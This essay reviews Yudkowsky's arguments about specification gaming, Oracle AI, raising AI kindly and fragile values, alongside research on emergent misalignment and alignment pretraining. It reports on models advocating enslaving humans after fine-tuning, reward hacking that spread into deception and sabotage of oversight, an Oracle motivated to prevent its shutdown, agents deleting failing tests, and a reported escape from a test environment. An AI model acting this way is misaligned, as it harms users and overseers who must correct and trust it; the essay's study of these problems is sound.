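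The reader Foster found this terrifying and asked how anyone could avoid the problem. Yudkowsky began his reply, "And yet somehow, bridges stay up." Engineers don't predict whether a bridge will stand by imagining what they would do in its place. He wanted a mathematical theory of Friendly AI that would allow predictions as precise as those engineers make about bridges, and he thought people could ignore vaguely optimistic arguments from designers who had no such theory.

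### When the optimiser has learned from people

Natural selection has no representation of what people want and, as Yudkowsky pointed out, no part that could be changed by an argument that foxes ought to restrain their breeding. That makes it a fair model for some machine learning systems, such as game-playing agents that learn only from a score, and such agents have found solutions that surprised their designers. It is a much worse model for a system that has learned from human writing.

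A reader of *Contaminated by Optimism* raised an early version of this objection, arguing that Yudkowsky needed a way to rank things by similarity to people and a reason to rank AI low. Yudkowsky asked in reply which AI the reader meant. An AI whose goals people had successfully shaped would resemble them in that respect, and its makers could reasonably expect it to do what they hoped. His warning was about processes that the forecaster doesn't control. The answer is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much control training gives.

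Another reader mentioned markets, where companies that seek only profit often produce things people like. Yudkowsky thought this was because human wishes affect profit through demand, which is why builders put up air-conditioned houses rather than tiny cells. A forecast based on what people want can be accurate if those wants affect the optimiser's score, but it may fail for anything customers can't see or don't pay for.

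Developers first train language models to predict text, most of which people wrote, so the models tend to propose solutions in roughly the order a person would think of them. A model asked about overdue books is likely to suggest reminders before it suggests that the library stop lending. The librarian's guess therefore has a causal basis that the biologists' guess about foxes lacked, because the model learned from people who think like the librarian.

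Later training may weaken that basis. Suppose developers let the model try its suggestions in a simulated library and reward it only for a lower count. If it proposes reminders 99 times in 100 and an end to lending once, the rare proposal earns the higher reward, so training will make it more common. If the model never proposes ending lending, this form of training can't reinforce it. The librarian's forecast is therefore more reasonable when the model starts with human-like suggestions, but it gets worse as the model has more chances to find a high-scoring plan that people dislike.

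### How people predict language models

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use one answer from a language model to predict how it will do on other questions. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

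For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to the first didn't change people's estimates of how it would do on the second. When their estimates did change, the changes followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could predict fairly well. According to BERT's predictions, people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). For instance, if a model failed an easy question, people tended to doubt that it could answer a hard one.

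Real models don't always fit such expectations. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions players had swapped in a football match, but failed an almost identical problem. It also answered a question about David Hume's theory of morality, but couldn't tell which of two simple stories described a clear wrong. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

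The researchers then measured how well eight models matched people's expectations. If *b* is a person's estimated probability that the model will be right, the expectation scores *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. A larger α suits someone for whom mistakes are more harmful. With α at 1, the model is worth using whenever *b* is above 50 per cent, and with α at 99, only when *b* is at least 99 per cent. They rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest at the 50 per cent threshold, with 0.569. At the 99 per cent threshold it scored lowest, with 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored highest, with 0.392.

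The gap at the higher threshold is small, and the study used BERT's estimates in place of people's actual judgements. But the result suggests that a capable model can earn users' trust on some questions and then leave them worse off on others than a weaker model would. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Someone who sees it solve the advanced problems will trust it with the basic ones, as they would trust a person.

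The study measured beliefs about whether a model would be right, not about which plan it would choose, so it doesn't test Yudkowsky's claim directly. It also didn't ask participants about other people's abilities, so it can't show that they were treating the model as a person. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and users may have learned since then where such systems fail. A direct test would ask people to rank several plans by their own preference and then predict which one a system with a stated goal would choose. Errors that leaned towards their own favourites would support Yudkowsky's account, especially among people who could state the system's goal correctly.

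## Raising an AI kindly, or building it only to answer questions

Two of the proposals Yudkowsky rejected seem to remove the need to predict an AI's plans. If people could bring up an AI to be kind, they could trust whatever plans it made. An AI that only answered questions would have no plans to carry out. Yudkowsky thought both proposals took for granted parts of the human mind that people rarely notice because everyone has them.

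### A lever without its machinery

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, posted on 31 July 2008, he retold a scene from an old science fiction series that he had heard about but never seen. A captain captures an alien ship that can dematerialise and fly straight through asteroids. He pries a lever off its bridge and carries it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. The scene is absurd because a lever does nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky saw the same mistake in the hope of raising an AI with loving and occasionally strict parents. His argument has four steps:

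1. Children often return kindness for kindness because natural selection gave them brains that respond in this way.
2. A response that depends on circumstances needs more machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to the coat.
3. An AI has no such machinery unless its design provides it.
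4. Programmers who don't know how to make an AI that is simply kind therefore don't know how to make one that becomes kind when people treat it well.

People overlook the inborn machinery that responds to upbringing because all children have it, while upbringing varies from one child to the next. The machinery is easier to notice when comparing species, since nobody expects a lizard to benefit from a human education. Children also don't just copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole with a full grammar, and Soviet schools failed to produce selfless workers. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI built to maximise paperclips would still do so after being raised by loving parents.

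The second step is the weakest. It is true of coats, but a program that can learn any language from examples may be simpler than one with all of French built in, because its programmers don't have to supply the vocabulary. Yudkowsky's own view that human values have no short description suggests the same may be true of kindness. However, a machine could learn what kindness is without becoming kind, so supporters of a loving upbringing still have to explain why it would make the machine kind.

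### Characters learned from text

Nobody programmed today's language models to respond to kindness, but a model will predict a novel or a quarrel better if it has learned how kind, resentful or deceitful people react. According to a hypothesis called the persona selection model, a language model learns many characters during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the hypothesis doesn't predict how coherent that character will be, or whether the character fully explains the model's behavior.

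Yudkowsky considered only mechanisms that programmers write. He asked whether they would code, line by line, a reaction that makes an AI with low social status hate them and plot rebellion. He was wrong that such reactions would need explicit programming, because a language model can pick them up from fiction. That is hardly reassuring, since a model that learns from human writing also learns how cruel people behave.

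Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence of this danger in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and advocated enslaving humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when Betley's team used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

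In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model fine-tuned on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning. Because a reward carries very little information, the researchers suspected that training drew on something already in the model.

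The researchers used a tool that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million components. The component that most strongly controlled the misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. In a model that had learned from insecure code, fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code also reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Both results suggest that the flawed code strengthened a tendency the model had already acquired in pretraining, since 6,000 programming answers could hardly have taught it to act maliciously from scratch.

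The educational version of Betley's experiment suggests that a model learns from what an example implies about its author. A teacher might write flawed code for a lesson, but someone who slips the same flaw into a customer's program is deceiving the customer. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect in reward hacking, earning a high reward or test score without doing the intended task. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, but much less when the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable. The effects of learning to cheat can also be narrower. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

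Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find out where the villainous components come from. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the components in four open-weight models. Many were about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on tidied versions of these human-written documents produced at most 4.58 per cent misaligned answers, and the model with that score was incoherent in 32 per cent of its answers. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another AI wrote from the documents produced up to 10.83 per cent misaligned answers, with only 5 per cent incoherent.

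One explanation is that the villain was already in the model and the question-and-answer format attached it to the assistant's role. Another, which the experiment could not rule out, is that AI-written phrasing has some effect of its own. The researchers also could not check whether the four models had seen these particular documents in pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to any talk of personas and favours an explanation based on how models generalise from their training data. If that is right, "villain" is a misleading name for what the model learned, but the model could still have learned it in pretraining.

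### Giving a model a better upbringing

If pretraining supplies the characters, developers might improve an AI by changing what it reads. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Each version read about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One read ordinary web text, and another read the same text without most of its discussion of AI. The other two also read AI-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs in difficult situations behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

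The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. The scenarios came from articles and textbooks on AI safety, and the added documents covered only the scenarios from the articles.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
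| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped even in scenarios they had not covered. All four models then went through the same further training as assistants. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time in the article scenarios, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. The simple idea that bad stories make bad AIs does not predict this. The good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

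Some researchers now explicitly propose raising AIs. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), Roland Aydin and colleagues suggest bringing up a model "much like a child" by rewriting its training text as first-person experience and arranging it in a sensible order. Three of them also worked on the experiment in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues. The researchers had another AI write short first-person comments expressing a chosen set of values, then inserted them in about a tenth of the pretraining documents. They used these comments throughout pretraining for one model with 3 billion parameters, and used the same comments only near the end for another.

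In moral dilemmas that neither model had trained on, the model trained with the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. With smaller models and less text, the difference was only about 4 points. Early exposure to the comments did not make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The benefit in the dilemmas also depended on later training that matched the character in the comments. Comments written in the third person did little to make a model follow the chosen values.

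Tice and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from starting early. Their models made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time if the good examples ran throughout pretraining, and 15.2 per cent if they appeared only in the last 1 per cent of it. The two teams used different texts and tests, so the best time to introduce values remains uncertain. Both teams also tested small models with multiple-choice questions, which is very different from testing an AI that acts on its own. *Formal Raising* (2026) adds that values a model absorbs from its training text are hard to inspect.

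These experiments are the closest anyone has come to testing the proposal that Yudkowsky mocked, and they partly succeeded. But they don't show that the plan he described would work, which was to take "a little AI of unspecified internal source code" and rely on its parents. The added text influenced networks that were also learning from an enormous amount of human writing, and that writing supplied the machinery Yudkowsky said was necessary. The experiments give no reason to expect the same text to improve a machine without that machinery.

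### A machine that only answers

*Dreams of Friendliness* concerns what Yudkowsky called an Oracle AI, a superintelligence that only answers questions. People who suggested it to him often said it would need no goals. He replied that very few possible outputs are good answers, so the machine must choose which information to gather, which methods to use and which answer to give. It needs some criterion to make those choices.

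People miss this, he thought, because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Someone who replies "7:30" when asked the time isn't aware of wanting anything, but they wanted to answer, and they relied on a watch they had chosen to buy and skills they had been learning since infancy.

He then argued that a powerful search for answers can be dangerous if its criterion leaves out most of what people care about. He imagined an AI filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that are quick to answer. This would be specification gaming, since it would help nobody who had wanted an answer.

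Some people then suggested giving the machine the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, with a score of minus infinity for any other effect. But a working computer moves electrons and spins its hard drive, which exerts a minute gravitational pull on things outside. Every option therefore scores minus infinity, and the machine has no basis for choosing among them. Even a tiny chance of a forbidden effect is enough, because one trillionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a silly version of the idea, though one he had heard. A better version would ignore trivial effects, but someone would have to define which effects are trivial, and that depends on what people value.

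He argued that making an Oracle safe would involve much of the work its supporters hoped to avoid, though he did not claim that an Oracle was impossible. A machine that could correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would have to solve the whole problem of Friendly AI.

### Does a criterion amount to a goal?

Yudkowsky was right that answering requires a criterion, but it doesn't follow that the machine has goals for the world. A route planner compares routes by length without trying to change the roads. In the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*, a reader called Shane proposed an Oracle of this kind. It would take in data, update a huge table of probabilities and stop, like a very advanced version of the file-compression program GZIP. People would then consult the table.

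Yudkowsky replied that if the predictor searched through every sort of program for the one that predicted best, it might find one that contained a dangerous AI. Shane accepted this but said his machine would use a much more limited method. Yudkowsky then asked whether the machine could infer Newton's laws, because one that couldn't would fall well short of an Oracle. Shane thought a version of it might reproduce the laws' effects in its predictions.

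Another reader showed that the Oracle's incentives depend on exactly how it is scored. If its score is the number of its predictions that people have confirmed so far, being switched off would stop the score from rising, so the Oracle would have a reason to prevent it. Shane's machine has no such reason, because it only updates its table and halts.

Language models have turned out to be more useful than Yudkowsky's reply to Shane would suggest. They are first trained to predict text, and a chatbot can explain Newton's laws and then do nothing until the next question. This supports Shane's view that a machine can answer a wide range of questions without pursuing a goal between them. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might have to plan its own research to find answers that nobody knows.

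### From chatbots to agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a program that replied in text, and a few months later began connecting it to outside services. Developers have since built agents that search the web, edit files and run code. The technical step from answering to acting is small, because a model can write a command as easily as a sentence. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the result to the model, in effect as a question about what to do next, and the model replies with another command.

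Developers had technical reasons to take this step. A model can't get today's train times from old training text, and it can check its code far better by running it. Yudkowsky had predicted that answering questions would create a subgoal of acquiring information. But developers gave the chatbots the tools to do this, and the chatbots did not break out to look for information. The developers could have gone on selling programs that only produced text.

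Readers of *Dreams of Friendliness* emphasised the commercial reason in 2008. One of them, Kaj, argued that people are slow and that competing companies would gain by taking them out of the process. If repairing a program takes ten attempts, and an employee needs three minutes to copy each suggestion, run it and report the result, the job takes half an hour. An agent that needs ten seconds per attempt finishes in under two minutes. Events have fit this argument better than Yudkowsky's, which was mainly about what a powerful Oracle might do in pursuit of its own criterion.

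Letting an AI agent run its own commands saves time but removes a safeguard. An employee who runs each command by hand can refuse one that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, whereas the agent may delete the test before anyone has seen the command.

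## Wishes, and why human values resist short description

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky argued that the natural remedy for a bad result, adding an instruction that forbids it, fails against a powerful optimiser. His example was an imaginary device with no mind, so nobody could blame the failure on malice or stupidity.

### The Outcome Pump

The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Someone who sets it for heads and then flips a coin will see heads, because a future that ends in a reset never happens. The device can't break the laws of physics, and if a request is too improbable, the time machine breaks down before the outcome can occur.

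Users can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, heads has a 99 per cent chance of a reset and tails a 1 per cent chance. Of 200 flips of a fair coin, about 100 land heads and 100 tails. Resets remove 99 of the heads and one of the tails, which leaves odds of 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Users can maximise a quantity with the same method. If a mysterious machine dispenses money, the user might set a reset chance of 99.999999 per cent for $10 and 99.99999 per cent for $100. The larger sum is then ten times as likely to escape a reset, and the user doesn't need to know the largest sum available.

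Yudkowsky's user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their mother is trapped inside. The Pump doesn't accept English, so the user identifies her body with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, quickly moving it away from the centre.

For example, suppose that without the Pump, firefighters have a 10 per cent chance of bringing her out, and there is a 0.01 per cent chance of an explosion that throws her much further. On a gentle setting, the rescue is 10 times as likely to escape a reset as her staying inside, and the explosion is 100 times as likely. On a steep setting, the rescue is 10,000 times as likely and the explosion 100 million times.

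| What happens to the mother | Without the Pump | Gentle setting | Steep setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 89.99% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| Firefighters bring her out | 10% | 52% | 9% |
| An explosion throws her out | 0.01% | 0.5% | 91% |

Both settings rank the three outcomes in the same order, with the explosion at the top, but only the steep setting favours the explosion enough to outweigh its low initial probability.

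### Why the patches fail

The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button as a safeguard, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. This only makes futures in which the user presses the button very rare. As the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls from the sky and kills them. The unpressed button was a proxy for a satisfied user, but it also stays unpressed when the user is dead.

The user might instead forbid any outcome that scatters the building's materials. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky compared such patches to the work of the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to write wishes without loopholes. Its wish for immortality allowed no disabling illness to last more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. He imagined that the project's wish for the burning building would have to define "mother" and rule out explosions, crumbling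 walls and a rescue worker who carries out her body after the fire.

Each patch to a wish records one result of a person's judgement but not the judgement that produced it. People object to blowing up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die, not because they were born with a rule against it. Someone who tries to write down every such objection ends up with an enormous table of possible events, like a programmer who builds a calculator by typing in the answer to every sum.

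Wishing for her to survive would be better, but it still leaves out a lot. The user would also prefer that she escape without burns, and that she be led out by a firefighter rather than seized by a giant purple monster. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though they would prefer to avoid it. Yudkowsky asked whether they would also accept the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether the answer would change if she had only eighteen months to live.

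Yudkowsky argued that people judge outcomes by a great many considerations, and that no short rule captures them all. A strong optimiser given a short rule will find outcomes that score well because they sacrifice something the rule leaves out. He concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The examples suggest, but don't prove, that a complete rule would be long. Yudkowsky accepted that some finite program could reproduce all of a person's judgements, but he didn't estimate its length. The failure of several short rules doesn't show that every short rule would fail. And a particular wish only has to include the values that distinguish between outcomes the optimiser can bring about, which may be few if it can only unlock a door. Yudkowsky's answer to this last point was that people can't tell in advance which of their values a powerful optimiser will put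 at risk.

A short request can be safe if the listener already shares the speaker's values. A friend who hears "get my mother out" won't consider blowing up the building. Yudkowsky thought that a genie that shared the speaker's values would need only the instruction "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", because the genie would already contain the long description. In a note added in 2024, he stressed that the essay is about how much a machine would have to value, not what it could understand.

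### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the claim that what people want has no short description. Fragility of value is the claim that leaving out one component can remove most of an outcome's worth. Either can hold without the other. A digital photograph takes millions of numbers to describe but looks the same if a few of them are wrong, while a door code has only four digits but is useless if one is wrong.

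In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its guiding goals inherit human morals in reliable detail, along with the standards by which people revise those morals. He imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether either has really happened. A third makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky wasn't certain this was possible.

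Yudkowsky thought the human appetite for novelty for its own sake was a peculiarity of our evolution that few other optimisers would share. Trying new things is useful to any mind, but he argued that it is useful only up to a point. Someone with 1,000 dinners ahead of them and 30 restaurants nearby could try each restaurant once and then eat at the best one for the remaining 970 dinners. Most people would be sick of that restaurant within a month, even though this is an efficient way to find good food.

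He also denied wanting the future to look human. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose lives he could never understand. But he regarded this openness as a human value too, and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to create such a galaxy.

Yudkowsky's claim about single errors is narrower than its reputation suggests. He said that there was more than one value whose omission alone could destroy all value, but that not every omission would. Losing all dislike of repetition is also a large change to a person's values, even if a few words can describe it. He didn't give a full defence in the essay, saying that it would draw on about three quarters of what he had written for the blog.

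### A theorem about missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed objectives that leave out something people care about. In their model, the world has L attributes that matter to a person, such as income or clean air. The person gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. The main assumptions are:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and more of any mentioned attribute raises the robot's score.
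- Resources are limited, so lowering one attribute makes room to raise another.
- The objective never changes, and the robot eventually pushes its score as high as the world allows, or upwards without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the robot could lower it further, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher.

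The person may still be better off in that final state. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot must eventually push the person's utility below any given level. The first is that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, which mathematically means that the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*. The second is that an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough. The guarantee covers every objective that leaves something out, however the robot optimises it, but it no longer holds if the compactness condition fails.

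An invented farm illustrates both conditions. It has two attributes, the harvest and the health of the river beside it, whose levels can add up to at most 20. Each unit of either is worth 3 points to the farmer up to a level of 10, and 1 point above that. River health below zero does active harm. The farmer tells an AI only to increase the harvest.

| Harvest | River | Worth to the farmer |
|---|---|---|
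| 4 | 16 | 48 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 16 | 4 | 48 |
| 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | −20 | 0 |
| 60 | −40 | −40 |

The AI's early work helps the farmer, but its later work does more and more damage. The outcome depends on how low the river can fall. If it can't fall below 7, the harvest stops at 13 and the farmer has 54 points, more than at the start. If it can fall to −40, the farmer's total also falls to −40. The damage also depends on diminishing returns. If every unit of harvest and river were always worth one point, each trade would leave the farmer as well off as before.

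Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the system's objective. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective includes.

The theorem supports Yudkowsky's claim that a strong optimiser sacrifices what a rule leaves out, but the result depends heavily on the assumption about resources. On a real farm, the crops may need water from the river, which would give the AI a reason to protect it as far as the harvest required. The theorem also covers only missing attributes, not wrong weights. An AI that valued each unit of river below 10 at 2 points instead of 3 would still stop at 10 and 10, but one that valued them at half a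 point would go on ruining the river for as long as it could.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer remedies. If the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any increase in its score can be a real gain for the person, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person can revise the objective regularly, as the farmer might by adding the river once the harvest reached 10. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The robot must also not hinder those revisions. The Regret Button fails this last condition because the Pump's search includes futures in which the user can't reach the button.

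### Has anyone shown that value is fragile?

Many readers took a broader lesson from Yudkowsky, that extreme optimisation of even slightly wrong values leads to a worthless outcome. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument for this. The closest he found was a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Two criteria may agree across familiar cases, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where they can stop agreeing. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong criterion may then be no better, by the right one, than an outcome picked at random. For example, distance from a burning building is a good guide to safety among the things firefighters do, but it becomes a terrible one once an optimiser can choose from everything physics allows.

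Carlsmith didn't consider this argument airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down, and sometimes it doesn't. Suppose a criterion scores every outcome within one point of its true worth, and the best outcome is truly worth 60. That outcome scores at least 59, so the outcome the optimiser chooses must also score at least 59, and is truly worth at least 58. A disaster requires the criterion to be badly wrong about some outcome that the optimiser can reach.

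He also pointed out that the argument applies to differences between people. Some of his friends would be content with endless bliss, or with happy lives in a simulation, and Yudkowsky's examples imply that their ideal futures would be worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. With unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it. If every small difference mattered this much, people couldn't even trust themselves after a book slightly changed their minds.

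Carlsmith found that conclusion unappealing, and he expected many people to do much better with such power than a paperclip maximiser would. He called it a convenient hypothesis, which nobody had yet defended, that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. The comparison shows that the general argument proves too much, but it is little reassurance about AI, whose values might differ from ours far more than ours differ from one another.

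*Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) gives a simple exception. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be perfectly happy in a future run by an agent that wants as many as possible. The essay also suggests that a little concern for others' values might prevent much of the loss when those others can be satisfied with modest resources.

### Limited optimisation and modest tasks

Perhaps nobody needs to build anything like the Outcome Pump. Yudkowsky made an exception for genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", and in the invented figures the gentle setting raised the mother's chance of rescue from 10 to 52 per cent. Carlsmith developed this objection in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He argued that AIs don't need long-term goals that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard, and that an AI with alien motives could still follow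 instructions safely in the situations that matter. He agreed that even minor flaws could be serious in a system that did pursue such goals, but he worried less about AIs of intermediate ability.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every useful AI needs perfect values, but a modest task doesn't guarantee limited optimisation. Getting one person out of one building is a modest task, yet it ended in disaster because the Pump searched so hard and could affect so much. The gentle setting also leaves the mother inside 47 per cent of the time, so a desperate user would be tempted to turn it up.

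AI agents now have a wide choice of methods for carrying out small tasks. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. Without being asked, it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and started a local web server to take measurements. It found the bug without causing any harm.

### The Genie coefficient

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan discuss Willison's experience in their *IEEE Spectrum* essay *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026). They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

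A genie-like agent can fail in two ways. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, takes a request literally and delivers something the user never meant. Asked to stop spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. A "golem" genie delivers what the user meant but disregards the harm it does along the way, for example by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight. Neither category includes ordinary mistakes, such as fetching figures for the wrong quarter, or cases in which an outsider tricks the agent.

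Schneier and Raghavan propose testing whether an AI agent does what a reasonable person would have taken a request to mean, which human judges would have to decide. The tests would offer tempting shortcuts inside a sealed copy of a real system, and some tasks would have no honest solution. Scores would reflect an agent's worst behaviour, the harm it could cause, and whether it did the job, since an agent that refused everything could otherwise get a perfect score. They also want to test the same model inside different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how freely it can act, to find out which restrictions work.

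The Genie coefficient is only a proposal, and the essay contains no formula or results. Using human judges is a sensible response to the complexity of value, because people can recognise a bad outcome without having listed it beforehand. But the designers of a test can plant only the shortcuts they have thought of, so a good score might be weak evidence about an agent that finds others.

Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, doubted that the tests could be run safely. He pointed out that OpenAI had admitted in the same week that models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the model repository Hugging Face.

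## Happiness or pleasure as an AI's only goal

"Make people happy" has the most serious philosophical support of the short wishes people have proposed for a powerful AI. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, so for them the wish covers everything that matters.

Some people who object to making happiness an AI's only goal think that other things matter too. Others doubt that anyone can tell a machine exactly what happiness is, whose happiness counts and how to add it up. And some worry about the means, since drugging people or altering their brains might be an easier way to make them happy than giving them good lives.

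A reply to one complaint may not answer the others. Whether a world of people drugged into bliss counts as specification gaming also depends on what the designers wanted. The AI has met the stated goal but not the intended one if they used "happiness" as shorthand for ordinary good lives, but it has done what they meant if they were thoroughgoing hedonists.

### The joy of discovery in a pill

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalled meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them. When Stock answered that the pills would be far more fun than doing the research, Yudkowsky agreed that they might be and said he would make sure never to take one for that reason.

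He accepted that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denied that happiness is their only reason. A writer with a headache may take ibuprofen mainly to finish an article, though the writer also welcomes the pain relief. To reduce all values to happiness, someone would have to show that it is the only result worth caring about, which is much harder than showing that it usually plays a part.

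Yudkowsky still thought happiness mattered. He saw no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures nobody will ever see. He thought a scientific discovery had its full value only if it was real and someone enjoyed it. He also cared whether people reached a good future by their own efforts or a hidden puppet master arranged it for them.

One reader replied that if Yudkowsky valued discovery, valuing it must make him happy. But this defines "happiness" as whatever a person ultimately wants, which gives an AI no reason to hand out pills instead of building laboratories. In *For the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Cooijmans (2014) favoured maximising pleasure over satisfying preferences, but wondered whether the two views were different representations of the same thing. They seem to differ, since the pill would give Yudkowsky more pleasure but frustrate his preference for discovery.

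The philosopher Robert Nozick described a more elaborate version of the pill in 1974. His experience machine can make someone feel that they are writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone who loves them back. Users forget that they have plugged in, so knowing it can't spoil the experience. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick's first version lasted two years at a time, and his 1989 version lasted for life.

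If a life is good for the person living it only because of how it feels, everyone should plug into the experience machine. Most people say they wouldn't, and philosophers long treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, the argument concerns what is good for one person. A hedonist who wants as much happiness as possible for everyone might stay outside to persuade two other people to plug in. If an AI could connect everyone at once, no one would have this reason to stay outside.

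### Do people refuse because they value reality?

People may refuse the machine because of status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. Felipe de Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked 72 undergraduates to imagine learning that they had lived their whole lives inside a machine, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students had no previous exposure to philosophy.

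He told one group of 24 that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He told the third group nothing about their real life. Only three students in the prison group, or 13 per cent, wanted to leave, compared with about half in each of the other groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the 13 per cent without mentioning the prison, which makes the preference for the machine look much stronger than it was. The roughly even split in the other two groups still fits the bias explanation better than the view that nearly everyone puts reality first.

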